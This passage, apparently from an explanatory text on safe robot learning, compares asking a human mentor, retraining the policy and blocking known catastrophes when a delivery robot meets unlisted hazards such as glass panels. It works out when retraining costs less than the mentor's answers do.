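| Ask a mentor | Until the answer arrives | One answer per alarm, including false ones | The robot doesn't notice the new state, or the answer is wrong |
| Retrain the policy | Days or weeks before the change, little afterwards | Building scenes, training and testing | The robot forgets an old danger or meets another unlisted one |
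| Block past catastrophes | None on later trips | An investigation after each accident | At least one accident for each entry |

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often the new state comes back. At 200 trips a day, the delivery robot reaches a panel about five times a day. Suppose each answer takes two minutes of a person's time, while adding glass to the simulator, retraining the robot and testing it again takes 40 hours. Retraining then saves work only if the panels keep appearing for more than 240 days, and the builders will probably have left by then. If twenty of these robots share one policy, retraining saves work after 12 days.

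The remaining risk can justify retraining the robot sooner. If it fails to notice one panel in ten and drives into it, it will break a panel every two days for as long as it relies on asking the mentor for help, however good the answers are.
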